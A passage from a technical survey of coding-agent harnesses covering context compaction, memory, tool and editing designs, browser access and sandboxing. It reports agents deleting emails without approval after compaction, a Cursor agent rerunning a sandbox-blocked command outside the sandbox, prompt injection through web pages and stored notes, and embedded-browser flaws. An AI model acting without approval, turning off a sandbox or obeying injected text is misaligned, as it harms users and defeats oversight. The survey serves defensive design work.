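A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In the program-rebuilding runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain how it started. Two other studies did find more violations after compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when it received a scripted message such as "continue", it deleted emails without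 approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that violations rose from 0 to 30 percent after compaction across seven models, with none when the summary kept the rule.

The obvious remedy is to store the user's constraints separately from the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model to copy constraints from the user's messages into a separate list, which preserved more than 90 percent of them. Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back alongside the summary. Training may also help. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains a model to write better summaries by rewarding it for finishing the task, but that reward would protect the user's constraints only if breaking them counted as failure.

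An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction in the email test, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. For actions that would be hard to undo, an approval policy seems safer because the harness enforces it regardless of what is in the model's context.

### Memory between sessions

Some platforms also save notes for later sessions so users don't have to explain the same project again. These platforms differ mainly in who writes the notes and whether anyone checks them.

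Codex CLI automates most of the process. After a user turns the feature on, a background job extracts useful facts from past sessions and removes secrets, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. A sub-agent without network access then merges the results into files. No person has to approve the changes, but the harness tracks them with the version-control program Git. OpenAI advises users to keep mandatory rules in project instruction files, not only in memories.

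Gemini CLI's model can edit its memory files directly with the ordinary editing tools. A sub-agent searches finished sessions for reusable skills, but it puts its proposals in an inbox, and the user decides which to apply. Barbaste and colleagues found no other system with such a review step.

Hermes lets the model write its own notes in two files, limited to 2,200 and 1,375 characters. The harness loads a fixed copy of them into each session to keep the cache intact. A note written during a session therefore doesn't affect the prompt until a later one. The size limit forces the model to be selective, but doesn't make the notes more accurate.

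A false note can last a long time. Suppose an agent sees a test suite fail during a network outage and saves a note that the tests are broken and can be ignored. Later sessions start with this note but without the error message that would explain it. The agent skips the tests, so it never finds out that they work. A hostile instruction that the agent copied into its notes from a web page can persist in the same way, even after the page is deleted.

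Automatic cleanup may not remove such a note either. *Codex CLI Memory Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex tends to keep frequently used memories and play down rarely used ones. Frequent use is a reasonable sign that a note is relevant, but a false note about the test suite could also be used in every session.

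## Tools for running commands and editing files

Much of the text in a session comes from tools. The 13 agents that Rombaut examined range from Aider, which has no tools and lets the user decide which files the model sees, to Moatless Tools, which has 37. Yet every agent that lets the model act on its own can read, search and edit files and run code. The designs differ mainly in how the model requests these actions, which affects what the harness can check and which mistakes the model makes.

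### Shell commands, typed tools and code

A model could search a project for a function in any of these three forms:

```
Shell:       grep -rn "parse_price" shop
Typed tool:  grep_text(query="parse_price", path="shop")
Code:        for f in Path("shop").rglob("*.py"):
                 if "parse_price" in f.read_text(): print(f)
```

A shell tool accepts any command as one string. A typed tool has a name and a fixed set of arguments, so the harness can identify which part of the request is a file path. When an agent acts through code, the model writes a short program, usually in Python, and the harness runs it.

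| Form | What the model must know | What the harness can check first | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Commands, their options and quoting rules | The text of the command, if it parses it | Malformed commands, edits that silently do nothing |
| Typed tools | The name and arguments of each tool, from the prompt | Types, paths, whether the model has read the file | Wrong arguments, calls to tools that don't exist |
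| Code | Python and its libraries | Syntax, but little about what the program will do | A crash halfway through a series of changes |

The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what typed tools can check. It rejects paths outside the project folder and blocks changes to a file that the model hasn't read or that someone has changed since the model last read it. After an edit to a Python file, it checks for syntax errors and undefined names and reports any it finds in the tool's result. Some harnesses also repair small mistakes, as Hermes does when it converts the text "42" to a number for a tool that requires one.

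Descriptions of typed tools take up room in the prompt. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Claude Code leaves most of its tools out of the initial prompt and lets the model search for them as needed. Codex CLI and Hermes do something similar, mainly for MCP tools.

A shell command is harder to check, but the harness can still inspect it first. Mistral Vibe, for example, parses the structure of each command before running it.

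### SWE-agent's interface for models

In 2024 there was good evidence that a plain shell held models back. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared the shell with its own interface designed for models. GPT-4 Turbo, the paper's main model, had trouble editing several lines at once with shell commands, and the shell gave no warning when an edit broke the code.

SWE-agent added a small set of commands on top of the shell. The file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, with line numbers. The search commands returned up to 50 results. If there were more, they returned a message suggesting a narrower query instead. The edit command replaced a range of lines. It checked each edit with a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code, and discarded any edit that introduced a serious error. Otherwise, it displayed the result.

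On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0 percent with this interface and 11.0 percent with only a shell, a difference of 7 points. Both prompts included a worked example. Without it, SWE-agent solved 16.3 percent and the shell agent 7.3, a difference of 9 points. The paper also reports a gain of 10.7 points, but that comparison is unfair because only SWE-agent's prompt included the example.

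The researchers also changed parts of the interface one at a time. The success rate fell to 10.3 percent without the editor and to 15.0 percent without the linter. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines reduced it to 12.7 percent. A search tool modeled on human editors, which showed one match at a time, did worse than no special search tool (12.0 against 15.7 percent), because the model tended to page through every match. One percentage point is only three tasks, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, but the editor's effect of 23 tasks is less likely to be.

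The SWE-agent team later dropped all these commands in mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is bash, the most common shell. The SWE-bench site now uses mini-swe-agent to compare models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared whole harnesses and found an average difference of only 0.2 points between mini-swe-agent and Claude Code across four models.

### Newer models with only a shell

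Harnesses differ in many ways at once, so Fan and colleagues kept the loop, planning and compaction fixed and changed only the tools. One version had seven typed tools for files, searching and the web, plus bash. The other had only bash for those tasks. They tested both versions with four open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, typed tools → bash only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, typed tools → bash only |
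|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | 13.5% → 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | 28.1% → 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | 44.9% → 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 128B | 68.6% → 45.4% | 37.1% → 43.8% |

The smallest model often failed by calling tools that weren't available. On Terminal-Bench, 66 percent of its bash-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. These results reflect the tool names the model learned in training as much as its skill with a shell.

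The largest model did better with only bash and cost 53 percent less on SWE-bench Verified. It did more in each command. Its largest edit in a run was typically 54 lines long instead of 18, and it returned less often to files it had already changed.

With only bash, Mistral's model lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified, where a third of its runs ended without editing any file, but gained almost 7 on Terminal-Bench. It can clearly use a shell, so a model's general strength doesn't determine which tools suit it. Fan and colleagues' figures don't really support their claim that bash saves capable models the most money on command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the largest model saved less than it did on SWE-bench Verified, and Mistral's cost per task rose from $2.22 to $2.75.

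Each setting had only one run per task, and on Terminal-Bench only the smallest model's drop was statistically significant. The typed tools also came with their own instructions, file checks and error reports, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave three models ten tries at each of 65 recent GitHub issues. Adding simple typed tools to bash left overall success about the same but made it more consistent, a benefit that may not show up in a single run. The estimated chance of solving a task nine times out of nine rose from 2.0 to 9.4 percent for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 25.2 to 28.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

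This is likely because the typed tools prevented small accidents. With only bash, Qwen made 1.64 edits per run that broke the code and 0.96 malformed commands. With typed tools, these fell to 0.19 and 0.01. Requests with a wrong target, such as a file that doesn't exist, rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because typed tools report mistakes that shell commands don't. The two stronger models made few such errors to begin with, and the typed tools increased their input tokens.

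SWE-agent's result therefore seems to hold for GPT-4 Turbo but not for models in general. Typed tools still help weaker models a lot and may make stronger ones slightly more reliable. A shell is often enough for a strong model on a well-specified task.

### Code as the action

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different replacement for separate tool calls, called CodeAct. The model writes Python, and the harness returns the program's output or error message as the observation. A program can store results in variables, test conditions and repeat an operation over many inputs, so one action can replace several tool calls.

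"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" compared tool calls written as Python code with calls written as JSON or plain text, on 82 tasks that needed several tools. Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent of the tasks with code and 53.7 percent with the next best format, and it needed about two fewer turns with code. The tasks covered areas such as travel planning and finance and used specially written tools, so the results are better evidence for the value of combining tools than for the value of Python in fixing bugs.

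Xu and colleagues tested Python on actual bug fixes. Agents using Python had similar success to those using bash alone, with up to 41.6 percent fewer steps and 56.3 percent fewer tokens. None of the three models became more consistent with Python, and Qwen became less consistent. The savings may not carry over to every agent. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) reports that the effect on cost differed between Claude and Codex agents, and between tasks that changed code and tasks that computed a result.

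Longer actions also make errors harder to contain. If a program edits 40 files and crashes on the 23rd, 22 files have already changed, and the model has to work out which ones. The harness could check the syntax beforehand but usually couldn't predict the crash. Codex CLI and OpenCode have modes that combine the two approaches by having the model write a script that calls the harness's tools. In principle, the harness can then check each call as the script makes it.

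### Four ways to change one line

File editing has produced more variety than any other tool. Suppose the online shop calculates its shipping fees in this file, and a user asks the agent to raise the export rate from 3 to 4:

```python
def domestic_fee(weight):
    fee = weight * 2
    return round(fee, 2)

def export_fee(weight):
    fee = weight * 3
    return round(fee, 2)
```

With a whole-file rewrite, the model writes out all seven lines, including the six that stay the same. This needs no matching and works well for short files, but for a file of 3,000 lines it is slow and expensive, and the model may drop or alter something while copying.

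With exact replacement, the model supplies the old text, `fee = weight * 3`, and the new text, `fee = weight * 4`. The harness makes the change only if the old text appears exactly once. If the model had chosen `return round(fee, 2)` as the old text, the harness would have found two copies and rejected the edit. The model would then have needed to include a neighboring line.

A patch marks the lines to remove and add, with unchanged lines around them to show the place:

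```
 def export_fee(weight):
-    fee = weight * 3
+    fee = weight * 4
     return round(fee, 2)
```

One patch can change several places in several files. Codex CLI has a variant of its patch tool that forces the model's output to follow the grammar of the patch format. This rules out malformed patches, but the lines a patch includes around each change can still be out of date.

Approximate matching can find the place to edit even when the model has quoted the existing text slightly wrong. It can be used with either replacement or patches. Models often get spaces, indentation or quotation marks wrong, and a refused edit adds at least one more step. In SWE-agent's 2024 runs, an attempted edit eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent once the first try had failed.

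#### When the file has changed

Now suppose the user adds a fixed export charge while the agent is working, so the line becomes `fee = 3 * weight + 5`. The model's context still contains the old version.

A whole-file rewrite would erase the user's change without warning, unless the harness checked whether the file had changed since the model read it. Exact replacement would find no match, return an error and leave the file as it was. The model could then read the file again and see the new charge.

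An approximate matcher that picks the most similar line would choose the wrong function. The model's old text differs from `fee = weight * 2` in one character out of 16, so they are 94 percent similar. The old text is only 70 percent similar to the line the user changed. The tool would raise the domestic rate from 2 to 4 and report success. A stricter threshold of 90 percent wouldn't help, because it would exclude the right line and keep the wrong one.

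Exact matching can change the wrong line if the user deletes the intended one and a single identical line remains elsewhere, because the harness then finds a unique match. More commonly, the text has changed or the model has reproduced it incorrectly, so the harness finds no match and leaves the file unchanged.

Platforms differ widely in how closely the text an agent asks to replace must match the text in the file. Pi ignores only differences such as trailing spaces and curly quotation marks. OpenCode tries nine matching methods in turn, some of which accept text that is only 65 percent similar, though it guards against matches of a very different size. Hermes accepts as little as 50 percent similarity for some blocks of code, but it validates all the changes in a request before applying any.

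A tool's description doesn't always match its behavior. OpenCode tells the model that an edit will fail if the model hasn't read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues found nothing in the tool's code that tracks whether the model has read the file.

### Changes in Mistral Vibe, Gemini CLI and OpenCode

Between April and July 2026, Mistral Vibe replaced its search-and-replace format with exact replacement of a unique string. Its tool for writing whole files can now only create new ones. Barbaste and colleagues take the switch as evidence that stronger models need less error tolerance from their editing tools. This may be true, but Vibe is weak evidence for it because, as they note, the old version used approximate matching only to suggest the closest text in error messages, never to apply an edit.

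Gemini CLI takes the opposite approach. If exact matching fails, its edit tool tries to match the text with different spacing, then with a pattern, then approximately. If all of these fail, it sends the request to a model for correction, along with a short statement of the edit's purpose. In the shipping example, the model might identify the new charge and change the 3 to a 4 on the right line. But this repair runs only if approximate matching fails, so it can't help when an approximate match has changed the wrong line. Barbaste and colleagues describe the repair step as an addition, but they also corrected their April account of the tool, so the step may be older than their comparison suggests.

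OpenCode now chooses the editing method based on the model. GPT models get a patch tool modeled on Codex CLI's instead of the ordinary edit and write tools, while other models get string replacement. The research harness in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) similarly uses patches for GPT models and string replacement for Claude and Qwen. Companies probably train their models on particular editing formats. If so, a harness that supports many models has reason to support several editing methods.

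There is no sign yet that one method will win. *SWE-Edit* (2026) calls bash plus exact replacement current best practice, but proposes having sub-agents view and edit files instead.

### OpenHands' default tools

OpenHands agents originally acted by writing code. The 2024 design, which Wang and colleagues based on CodeAct, gave the agent three general abilities: running shell commands, running Python and using a browser. The developers added a special function only if the model couldn't easily write the code itself or if the job required another model, such as one for transcribing speech. Under this rule, they included a function for replacing certain lines in a file but not one for reading spreadsheet files, because models already knew a Python library for reading them.

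The current software kit relies more on typed tools. Its standard agent has a terminal, a file editor, a task tracker for its plan and, where a browser is available, browser tools. Unlike in mini-SWE-agent, the terminal keeps its state, so changing folders in one command affects the next. The kit's standard set no longer includes a separate Python tool, but the agent can run Python from the terminal.

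The OpenHands file editor has five commands: view, create, replace, insert and undo. The replace command works only if the text to be replaced matches the file exactly and appears there only once. OpenHands also includes a patch tool and a version of Gemini CLI's edit tool.

### Why a short tool list is a weak limit

An agent without editing tools can still change files if it has a shell, as with OpenCode's "explore" agent. Xu and colleagues list shell equivalents for each of their typed tools: `grep` searches, `sed -n` shows part of a file, `sed -i` replaces text, and `cat` can create a file. They also found that 97 percent of the 100 Python actions they inspected did something a bash-only agent could do too. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the largest model solved more tasks when seven typed tools were removed.

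Shell commands bypass the checks built into typed tools. A harness may block its edit tool from changing a file the agent hasn't read, but `sed -i` can still change that file. Similarly, a rule that keeps the edit tool inside the project folder doesn't stop a shell command from changing files elsewhere.

Allowing only a few harmless-looking commands also restricts an agent less than it seems to, because those commands can run code the agent wrote. For instance, `pytest` runs test files that the agent may have just rewritten. An approval policy can stop a command before it starts, and a sandbox can limit what the resulting program reaches, whichever tool started it.

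Typed tools make an agent easier to supervise, since a person can read a proposed edit more quickly than a long shell command. Claude Code's instructions give this as a reason for the model to prefer them. But a tool list strictly limits what an agent can do only if none of the tools can run arbitrary code, and without such a tool the agent can't run the project's tests.

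## Browsers and web access

An agent with a shell can download a web page using a command such as `curl`, if its network access allows it. Many platforms still add dedicated web tools, because raw pages are long and some only work in a real browser.

### Search, fetch and browse

A search tool takes a query and returns a list of links, usually with short extracts. It helps when the agent doesn't know where to look, for example when a function fails because its library has changed since the model was trained. It can also lead the agent to the published answer to a benchmark task.

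A fetch tool takes a web address and returns the page as text, which is enough for most documentation. But a simple fetch doesn't run JavaScript, which many sites use to build their content after loading, so some pages come back almost empty.

A browser operated by the agent runs a page's code and accepts clicks and typing. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company that offers browser tools for agents, recommends a plain fetch when the agent doesn't need the finished page. It suggests a browser for checking layout, finding errors that occur as the page runs, measuring performance and taking screenshots. An agent also generally needs a browser to use a service through its website, such as an internal dashboard that requires a login.

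An agent may need all of these for one job. To add a payment method to the online shop from the earlier examples, it might search for the payment company's current documentation, fetch the relevant page, write the code and then open the checkout in a browser to test it.

Browser tools make the prompt longer even when the agent doesn't use them. Anthropic warns that connecting Claude Code to Chrome by default increases context use, because the harness then always loads the browser tools and their instructions.

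Cloudflare reduces the number of tools by having the model write code, much as in CodeAct. The model gets one tool for looking up browser commands and another for running a program that uses them, instead of separate tools for clicking and taking screenshots. This gives the agent access to everything the browser's debugging interface can do.

### One click in OpenHands

In the 2024 design that Wang and colleagues described, OpenHands ran Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on, inside the session's container. It controlled the browser through Playwright, a library for operating browsers from a program. The model could open addresses, click, type and scroll by writing commands in a small language from BrowserGym, a research toolkit for web agents.

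Suppose the agent has raised the shop's export rate from 3 to 4 and wants to check the shipping calculator. A simplified, invented view of the page might look like this:

```
[12] textbox 'Weight (kg)', value '5'
[15] combobox 'Destination', value 'Export'
[18] button 'Calculate'
[21] text 'Shipping: not calculated'
```

The model writes `click('18')`. OpenHands records this as an action and sends it to a server program inside the container, which makes the browser click. The page's own code then calculates the fee and updates the text.

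Next, the browser software collects an observation. It includes the page's HTML source and its DOM, the structure that the browser builds from the source and that scripts can change. It also includes a screenshot, a list of open tabs, and the accessibility tree, a simpler outline that browsers produce for screen readers.

The agent's code turns the observation into a message for the next prompt, and its developers can choose which parts to include, so the model may not read all of it. If the message contains the updated outline, line 21 should now read "Shipping: 20.00". If it reads "Shipping: 15.00", the shop is probably still running the old code, which the agent might not discover by rereading the file it edited.

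### Text or screenshots

The number of tokens in a text observation depends on how much the page contains, while the number in a screenshot depends mainly on its size in pixels. A short form therefore takes few tokens as text, but the full HTML of a large page can take a great many, since much of it controls appearance or loads scripts.

Page text also adds to the cost of every later step. If the agent reads a 15,000-token page at step 10 of a 50-step run, that page adds 600,000 input tokens over the remaining 40 steps, before any caching or trimming. A 2,000-token outline of the page would add 80,000.

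A text description of the page lets the model click more precisely. The model can choose a button by its number, whereas with only a screenshot it has to estimate the button's position and may miss. The text also includes details that are hard to see in a screenshot, such as whether a button is disabled.

But an outline of a page can leave out the problem. It may list a button without showing that a cookie banner covers it, or show an icon as a nameless button because the developer never labelled it. A chart drawn as a picture may not appear at all. To fix a bug such as "the menu overlaps the logo on small screens", the agent needs a screenshot or exact measurements from the browser.

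A sensible default for coding agents is probably to use the outline to find and click things, and to take a screenshot when appearance matters. This keeps most observations short, but the agent has to recognize when the outline isn't enough.

### Why OpenHands had a separate browsing agent

The main OpenHands agent in 2024 had limited support for browsing. It could handle simple requests itself and hand more complex ones, such as navigating a site and submitting forms, to a specialized BrowsingAgent.

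As with other sub-agents, using a browsing agent kept long page descriptions out of the main agent's history but made the main agent depend on the browsing agent's report. If the browsing agent reports only that "the form doesn't work", the agent fixing the code may not learn which button failed or what error appeared.

OpenHands' current standard agent can use a browser itself. This suits web development better because the same agent can change the code, look at the result and try again.

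Wang and colleagues presented BrowsingAgent as a simple baseline, with no worked examples in its prompt. Their 2024 evaluation suite included two browsing benchmarks: WebArena, which tests planning on realistic websites, and MiniWoB++, which uses short tasks on artificial pages. Both test whether an agent can use a site that someone else has built, so they are weak evidence about whether a coding agent will notice that a checkout page it built itself is broken.

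Wang and colleagues evaluated the newer OpenHands software kit on benchmarks including SWE-bench Multimodal, which is closer to web development because its bug reports contain images. But an agent can read the image in a report and fix the code without operating a browser, so the score doesn't isolate the benefit of browser tools.

### Testing the agent's own web pages

Some coding tools now include browser testing as a standard feature. In July, GitHub (2026) made browser tools for its Copilot agent generally available in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

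Microsoft's *Build and validate a web app with browser tools* gives an example in which the agent builds a calculator and then tests it by pressing the buttons. The guide specifies the expected result of each check in advance. For instance, dividing 7 by 0 should display "Error", not "Infinity". Another check enters "9 +", presses Clear and then enters "2 + 3 =", which should give 5. This detects a calculator that clears its display but keeps the unfinished addition in memory.

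Tests that call the calculation code directly could miss that mistake and simpler ones, such as a button that isn't connected to anything. Microsoft's *Use browser tools with agents* describes another check, for a to-do list, in which the agent adds a task, marks it complete and reloads the page to see whether the change was saved. If a step fails, the agent fixes the code and repeats the sequence.

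If the person didn't supply the expected results, an agent that misunderstood the request could build the wrong thing, test it against the same misunderstanding and report success. A one-time browser check also leaves no test to rerun later unless the agent adds the same steps to the project's automated tests.

These guides show how to set up such tests, but they are not evidence of how often agents find their own mistakes.

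### Private sessions and the user's logins

A browser stores cookies, small pieces of data that sites use to recognize a signed-in user. Whether an agent's browser has the user's cookies largely determines what it can do online.

The browser in OpenHands' 2024 container was separate from the user's own. VS Code offers a similar separation without a container. A page the agent opens gets a temporary session that shares no cookies or storage with other tabs. Microsoft recommends these temporary sessions for local apps and public pages. When a task depends on a page's existing state, the user can share a page they have opened themselves.

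Codex users choose between a built-in browser and their own Chrome. OpenAI's *In-app browser* says that Codex asks before using a website unless the user has already allowed it. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the built-in browser for previews and public pages, and Chrome for sites that need the user's login, such as Gmail and Salesforce.

OpenAI's instructions differ on whether people can sign in to websites in the built-in browser. The Codex documentation rules out signed-in pages, but *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to enter credentials only in the browser and never in the chat, which suggests that signing in is now possible. If so, the built-in browser can also collect logins over time, though they remain separate from those in Chrome.

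Google lets other agents connect to a running copy of Chrome through MCP after the user clicks "Allow". Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* notes that agents often fail when asked to sign in. The user can sign in first and then let the agent take over, for example to debug a company dashboard.

A browser without any logins can still reach private pages if it is on a private network. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.145*, from November 2026, describes a preview feature that loads pages through the remote machine where the agent is running. This lets a developer open a test site on that machine as if it were local. The browser can presumably also reach other internal sites that the machine can access, so the domain allowlists and blocklists that company administrators can set matter here too.

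#### One agent reading several sites

Ordinary browsers keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. In an example from the University of Washington, someone has an unsafe site open in one tab and a bank account in another, and the policy prevents the unsafe site from reading the bank's page.

An agent that can use both tabs gets around this separation because text from both sites ends up in the same context window. It could copy an account number from one site into a form on the other without either site's code breaking the policy. This could happen by mistake or because a page contained a prompt injection.

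The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks of this general type on agentic browsers, which have an agent built in. According to its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), an agent without proper isolation can expose any data or service that the user's browser can reach. Trail of Bits mainly recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Under such a policy, an agent that had read a private page might need permission before sending anything from it to a different site.

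That would slow some useful tasks, since people often want an agent to move information between sites. But for most web development, the agent only needs the test site and some public documentation, so using a separate browser without the user's logins removes much of the risk with little effect on its work.

### Flaws in five embedded browsers

A separate set of cookies doesn't protect the computer if the browser gives pages too much access. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published flaws in the browsers built into five coding tools. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) lists three rules that an ordinary browser enforces: a page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls the address bar. Each of the five tools broke one of these rules. The tools' makers had loosened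 them so that the agent could preview a project or read an open tab.

| Tool | Design fault | Status on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Any web page could put content into the agent's input | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could report a false address to the user and the agent | Fixed on 13 October in version 1.1.29 |
| OpenAI Codex | A local page could read files anywhere on the computer | Not fixed; OpenAI said it was working on it |
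| VS Code | The limit on which files a page could read didn't cover its background scripts | Not fixed; Microsoft rejected the report |
| Claude Desktop | The same fault as in VS Code | Unclear; Anthropic rejected this report but accepted a matching one from another company |

The dates and statuses come from *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is partly advertising, but considers the technical details well documented. GitHub had found and fixed the Copilot flaw before Forever Security reported it.

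The file-reading flaws were the most widespread. On the researchers' computer, a local page could collect private keys and access tokens and send them to an outside server after one click. The remedy is to apply the same file limit to everything a page starts, including background scripts, and to deny access to files outside the project by default.

Microsoft and Anthropic rejected the reports because their tools first ask whether the user trusts the project folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that everyone grants that trust because the tools are unusable without it. Both sides have a point. Someone who trusts a project and runs its code without a sandbox has already given that code access to most of their files. But it isn't obvious that trusting a folder means agreeing to share files outside it, and a user who sandboxes the agent's commands would not expect a preview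 page to bypass the sandbox.

In the Cursor test, a malicious page led the agent to ask to run a command, and the user approved it with one key press. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. The agent then ran it again without the sandbox, although nothing on the page had told it to. The researchers found that the result depended on the model, so a different model might have stopped. A safer design would prevent the agent from turning off the sandbox, or require a separate, clearly worded approval first.

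An embedded browser can also be unsafe because it is out of date. OX Security counted at least 94 known vulnerabilities in the components underlying Cursor's browser. OX Security's demonstration only crashed the browser, but the company argues that an attacker could use such flaws to run code. The tool's maker needs to release browser security updates promptly, because updating Chrome doesn't update a separate browser inside an editor.

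Users can avoid some of these problems by opening unfamiliar local pages in their ordinary browser, which restricts such files more tightly. Cornelißen recommends also using it to sign in, because an embedded browser may show a false address.

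## Sandboxes, network limits and stored credentials

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent's commands can reach, whichever tool started them. It doesn't restrict parts of the platform that run outside it, such as a browser built into the editor.

### From direct execution to a separate computer

With direct execution, every command runs with the user's permissions. All the user's tools and logins therefore work as usual, but a mistaken command can delete anything the user could delete. OpenHands' *Overview* of its sandbox options calls direct execution "unsafe, but fast".

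Operating-system restrictions add the first real barrier. A program can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a request known as a system call, and the kernel can refuse. Coding agents mostly rely on four mechanisms:

- Landlock, on Linux, lets a program give up access to chosen files and network ports before it runs anything risky.
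- Seccomp, also on Linux, filters system calls, so it can block whole kinds of request.
- Bubblewrap gives a Linux command its own view of the files, processes and network. The command can't reach what isn't in that view.
- Seatbelt, on macOS, applies a written profile of allowed operations.

On Linux, Codex CLI uses Bubblewrap to make the file system read-only except for chosen folders, and it can also cut off network access. According to Barbaste and colleagues, a few locations stay read-only even inside a writable project, including the Git records and Codex's own settings. The agent can still read files that it can't change, so private files elsewhere on the computer need a separate rule to block reading.

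A container uses similar kernel features but starts from an image, a packaged file system with its own programs. The agent sees only the image and any folders the user mounts, or shares with the container. An image also makes a session easier to reproduce on another computer. But the container uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can undermine the separation.

gVisor, from Google, runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the agent's commands and the host. It handles most system calls itself, which leaves a hostile program less of the host's kernel to attack.

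A microVM has its own kernel. The program that runs it, the virtual machine monitor, uses the processor's virtualization features to keep that kernel separate from the host's. An agent would normally have to exploit a flaw in the monitor to take over the host. Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source product from the container company Docker, runs coding agents in microVMs.

An agent running on a provider's remote machine can't touch local files that the user hasn't uploaded, but the provider receives the code and often some credentials too. An April advisory from Daytona (2026), which rents out remote sandboxes, describes a flaw that let a credential enter a sandbox. The credential carried the permissions of the account that had launched the sandbox, so anyone who stole it could have opened the organization's other sandboxes. Daytona's proxy, a program that relays network requests, now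 removes the credential before it reaches the sandbox. The company deployed the fix within five hours of the report.

The approximate start-up times below come from a comparison by Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*.

| Isolation | What enforces the limit | What the agent still shares with the host | Start-up | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | The user's account permissions | Everything the user can reach | None | None until something goes wrong |
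| Operating-system restrictions | The host's kernel | The kernel and permitted files | 30 ms with Bubblewrap | Some tools need extra folders |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel and mounted folders | 300 ms | The image needs the project's tools |
| gVisor | A second kernel, run as a program | Part of the host's kernel, mounted folders | 200 ms | Slower system calls, some incompatible build tools |
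| MicroVM | The virtual machine monitor and the processor | The hardware and mounted folders | 100 ms with Firecracker | Needs virtualization support |
| Remote machine | The provider | Whatever the user uploads or connects | Varies | Rental fees and file transfers |

A stripped-down microVM can start faster than a container, even though it provides stronger isolation. But Wang and Zheng describe timing only Docker and their own tool, so the other startup figures are rough.

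Convenience also depends on the user's computer. On a Mac, Docker containers already run inside a Linux virtual machine. A Linux microVM also can't test a native Mac app, as Prasakis notes in *SideKernel* (2026). With Docker's remote sandboxes, users pay for computing by the second and set a timer of 1 to 24 hours. They can't change the credentials, tools or network policy after launch, so anyone who forgets a permission has to start again.

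### Sandlock's speed measurements

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds on each becomes noticeable. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, a Linux sandbox, to avoid that delay without needing administrator rights or an image.

Sandlock uses Landlock to enforce rules the user can set in advance, such as which folders are writable, and seccomp to block risky system calls. A supervising program handles decisions that depend on what a command is doing, such as which address it is trying to contact. If the supervisor can't check a request safely, Sandlock refuses it.

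On a six-core computer with 8 GB of memory, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, for a total of about 6. The same command in a new Docker container took about 44 times as long. Wang and Zheng also ran Redis, a database, to see whether the sandbox slowed a program once it was running. Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within measurement noise. In Docker, it reached about 76 percent of its speed without a sandbox.

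Network traffic is slower when the supervisor checks each message. A round trip between two local programs went from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is still far shorter than a model call.

The comparison with Docker exaggerates what most users would gain. A harness can start one container per session and run every command in it, so the startup delay for 100 commands would be about a quarter of a second instead of about 26 seconds. Redis is also an odd choice for representing a coding agent's work, since an agent's commands are more likely to compile code or read thousands of small files. Cong Wang works for the company that publishes Sandlock.

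The evidence on Sandlock's security is weaker than the evidence on its speed. Sandlock passed all ten of the researchers' checks, such as refusing to read a file outside the permitted folders. These checks show that the rules work as configured, but nobody in the study tried to break out of the sandbox. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock does not defend against kernel flaws and recommend a microVM for hostile code on machines that several customers share.

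Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until the harness accepts or discards them. That would help when an agent makes a mistake in a writable project folder, because a fast sandbox alone cannot undo it.

### What the platforms ship

The table shows what Barbaste and colleagues found in the July 2026 source code. Their audit doesn't cover Goose.

| Platform | Isolation it ships | Details |
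|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Containers and remote workspaces | The software kit runs directly on the machine unless the developer chooses otherwise |
| Codex CLI | Operating-system restrictions | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, processes with reduced permissions on Windows |
| Gemini CLI | Operating-system restrictions, containers or gVisor | File and network rules vary with the approval mode |
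| mini-SWE-agent | Containers or Bubblewrap | The user picks the environment |
| Hermes | Containers and remote machines | No operating-system isolation when it runs locally |
| OpenCode | None | Relies on permission rules |
| Pi | None | Extensions can add a sandbox or a microVM |
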